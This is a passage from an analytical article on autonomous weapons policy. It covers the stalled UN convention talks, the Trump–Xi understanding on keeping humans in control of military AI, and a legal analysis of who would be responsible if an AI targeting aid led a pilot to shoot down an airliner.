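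Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, whereas JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames opposition from both the United States and Russia. Campaigners also blamed both countries. Because the convention decides by consensus, either country could have stopped the proposal alone.

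ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The outcome changes nothing for pilots or commanders for now. International forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could pursue it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One option is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and in December 2024 backed further talks on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. Another is a separate negotiation among willing states, which is how the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were made after talks under the convention disappointed those states. Such a treaty could be agreed quickly and set strict rules, but it would bind only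 the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on human control

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva talks ended. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the administration prefers to call "SI" (super intelligence). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him at length.

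Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a single missile shot. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A single BVR engagement during a war would probably not be a major operation, so under the narrower wording, both countries could use fully autonomous fighters once a person had ordered the campaign.

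China's written account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention weapons or any agreement by Trump.

China and the United States had put more in writing in September, though not about weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an uncrewed fighter shot down the wrong aircraft, a working channel could be more useful than a principle about human control, because each side could quickly explain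 that it had not meant to start a war.

The only public record of the November understanding appears to be Bessent's spoken account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so a treaty based on the understanding looks unlikely soon.

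In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent when both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as parallel restraint, because each side already thought human control was a good idea and neither made its policy depend on the other's. That can work for nuclear weapons, where neither side gains much from delegating the decision to software. In air combat, a few seconds may decide who survives, so each side has more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

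### If the target proves to be an airliner

Suppose a fighter pilot is directing four CCAs during a war. A software aid labels a track hostile and recommends a shot. The pilot has fifteen seconds to decide and approves it, and the missile destroys an airliner whose transponder had failed. How far the pilot, the commander, the state and the developer are responsible depends mostly on facts that the approval doesn't reveal.

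The pilot probably did not commit a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers intentional attacks on civilians, and an honest belief that the target was a fighter generally rules out that intent. But a court at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough, which might apply to a pilot who approved everything without looking. National military law can also punish negligence. In January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators found that the operator had fired without permission, and an Iranian court sent the unit's commander to prison.

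The commander's legal position is less obvious. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished, so the doctrine doesn't apply if the pilot committed no crime. But people who plan attacks also have a direct duty to take precautions, and the commander chose the decision aid, the area and how many aircraft to assign to one pilot. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive's duty of appropriate care covers commanders as well as operators. A commander who gave a pilot more recommendations than anyone could check would have a weak defence.

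The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do and nobody has to prove which individual was at fault. Even so, lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake in war breaks the law. Outside armed conflict the rule is stricter, since the international convention on civil aviation forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2025 the council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had broken its obligations when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine. States sometimes pay without accepting liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

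The developer is the least likely to face a court, at least in the United States. Families of people who died on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the law does not allow such claims over combat. American courts also protect contractors that built equipment to a specification the government had approved, if they warned the government of dangers they knew about. A company that hid bad test results would lose this protection, but perhaps not the one for combat claims.

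| What investigators find | Who would bear more of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| The display warned that IFF was unreliable, and the pilot approved without looking | The pilot |
| The commander moved the aid from open ocean to an airline route without new tests | The commander |
| Approved rules treated every silent track as hostile | Senior commanders and the state |
| The company knew that the aid mislabelled airliners and did not tell the air force | The developer |
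| Every part worked as tested, and nobody had a reason to doubt the label | Perhaps no individual, though the state might still pay |

The last row is the "responsibility gap" that campaigners often warn about. Software didn't create this gap. People made the decisive errors in the case of Flight 655, but the reviewers found that the captain had acted reasonably, and no court convicted anyone. Aids like this one could widen the gap by spreading the relevant knowledge among more people. The programmer knows how the label works, the tester knows its error rate, and the commander knows the traffic, but the pilot has to decide within fifteen seconds without any of that information.

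A pilot can also be blamed unfairly for the actions of a system they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A pilot who approved the shot is easy to blame, especially if the air force has promised that only humans decide when to fire. An air force that wants its pilots to accept responsibility for firing should be able to show, from the aircraft's records, what the pilot saw and what a reasonable person could have done with that information in the time available.
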